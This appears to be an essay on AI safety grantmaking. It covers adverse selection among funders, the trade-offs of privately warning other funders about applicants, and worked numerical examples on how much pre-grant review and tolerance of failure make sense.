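A funder faces adverse selection when better-informed funders have already turned down many of its applicants, which tends to leave it with a worse pool. In an invented example, 30 of 100 applicants have serious problems. The first funder investigates carefully and rejects 24 of those 30, along with 21 of the 70 sound applicants. All 45 then apply to a second funder. Of these, 53% have serious problems, compared with 30% of the original 100.

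The second funder shouldn't reject them all, because 21 are sound. Linch says the main reason for rejection is that a project's expected benefits don't justify its cost, and another funder may reasonably disagree. The reason matters a lot, because the second funder would learn nothing from a rejection if the first had run out of money and chosen by lottery.

Some donors make the problem worse by guessing what another funder will decide. Several told a fund manager that they had backed a project because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would back it, and they could act faster. In several cases, the fund had already rejected the project.

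New funders are especially exposed to this because they have no files on past applicants. *Closing the LTFF* says that few other funders made AI safety grants when the fund began in 2017, but several now run large programmes and more are starting.

### Whether to warn other funders

In the discussion under Linch's post, Scott Alexander asked why grantmakers didn't have a private channel for asking each other about applicants. Linch replied that they were working on one. The Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes fairly systematically for about a year. Caleb Parikh of EA Funds said that data protection still made comparing notes difficult for most applications.

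A commenter called Yellow objected that if a claim is too private or unfair to publish, the same concerns apply to sharing it privately. Yellow thought funders should denounce plagiarism and faked data publicly, and leave each other to judge quality for themselves. Yellow also thought someone who had failed to deliver on one small grant should usually get a fresh start elsewhere. Another commenter was uncomfortable with funders sharing anything they wouldn't also tell the applicant.

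Linch proposed that funders tell each other some, but not all, of what they know about a grantee. They would disclose any earlier grant, their judgement of private outputs, and what an outside expert had told them about a field the next funder didn't know. They would also share their conclusions about someone's character, even when they couldn't share the evidence. They would not pass on their opinion of published work, which others could read for themselves, or things said in confidence, such as a family tragedy that had stopped a project.

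That last item worries me most, because the second funder can't check it and the applicant has no chance to respond. If three funders then decline the same person, a fourth may treat the rejections as three independent warnings, even though they all came from one conversation.

Linch's own list includes a case where a warning would have been wrong. A few things in an applicant's history had seemed mildly worrying, but before Linch could finish investigating, another funder made the grant, apparently without doing the same checks. Linch later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true. If Linch had shared these worries, a sound project might have lost its funding.

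A public statement is easier to challenge than a private one, but a mistake in it can harm someone for years. In many countries, people can sue over false statements that damage their reputation, including some sent privately. It is much safer to write "We paid for a dataset in March, asked for it three times and have not received it" than "this person is a fraud", and more useful to the next funder.

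The federal misconduct rules suggest a workable compromise. Until an institution reaches a final decision about misconduct, it can name the people involved only to those who need to know, which can include journals and collaborators. It can still warn others during that time that data may be unreliable. A private funder could also wait for a finding before it names anyone to other funders, and give that person a copy of the warning and a chance to reply. If there is an urgent danger, such as a leaked key or a hazardous file, the funder should warn those affected immediately.

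A simpler measure is to ask applicants who else has funded or rejected the project, and whether the funder may contact them. Austin, who helps run Manifund, thought such checks were worthwhile for grants above roughly $50,000. Manifund had consulted other funders on only about two of its first 20 grants, because each request interrupts someone and delays the applicant's money.

### How many failures to accept

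Austin also questioned whether funders should put much effort into avoiding bad grants. He compared AI safety funding to early investment in start-ups, where one enormous success can pay for 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman replied that investors can lose only the money they invested, while a grant can do harm, for example by funding someone who handles dangerous information carelessly.

Austin answered with two imaginary sets of 100 projects, scored by how much good or harm they do. In the first, one project scores +1000, four score −100 and the rest score about zero, so funding everything works well, with a total of +600. In the second, two score +1000 and three score −1000, so funding everything works very badly, with a total of −1000.

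His numbers can also be used to judge when a check before funding is worthwhile. Suppose a broad review stops half of the harmful projects but also rejects 30% of the best projects because they look strange. A narrower review that looks only for signs of danger, such as a record of faked data, also stops half of the harmful projects but rejects only 5% of the best. The table gives average totals before subtracting the cost of the reviews.

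| Set of projects | Fund everything | Broad review | Narrow review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at +1000, four at −100 | +600 | +500 | +750 |
| Two at +1000, three at −1000 | −1000 | −100 | +400 |

In the first set, the broad review does more harm than good even if it is free. In the second, it adds 900 points, so it is worth spending up to 9 points per project on it. The narrow review helps in both. Nobody knows which set AI safety resembles more. Austin's intuition is that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often look unpromising at first, as his own company did to several investors and funders.

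This argument applies mainly to choosing projects. Opening a finished dataset, or asking why there isn't one, can't stop an unlikely idea from getting its first grant. A funder that expects 95 out of 100 projects to achieve almost nothing should tolerate failure, but it still needs to know which five mattered and whether the others did the work they were funded to do.

More investigation before a grant often changes nothing. Linch (2022), in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, argues that clearly good and clearly bad applications need little of it. Most borderline applications are only slightly better or worse than the funder's threshold, so a wrong decision makes little difference. The exceptions are projects that could do either great good or great harm, where more investigation could show which.

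For a typical borderline grant, a day of investigation might have a 5% chance of changing the decision, and a better decision might be worth $20,000. That makes the day worth $1,000 on average, about what it costs. If the same day had a 5% chance of preventing $1 million of harm, it would be worth $50,000, and the funder should probably pay for several more days.
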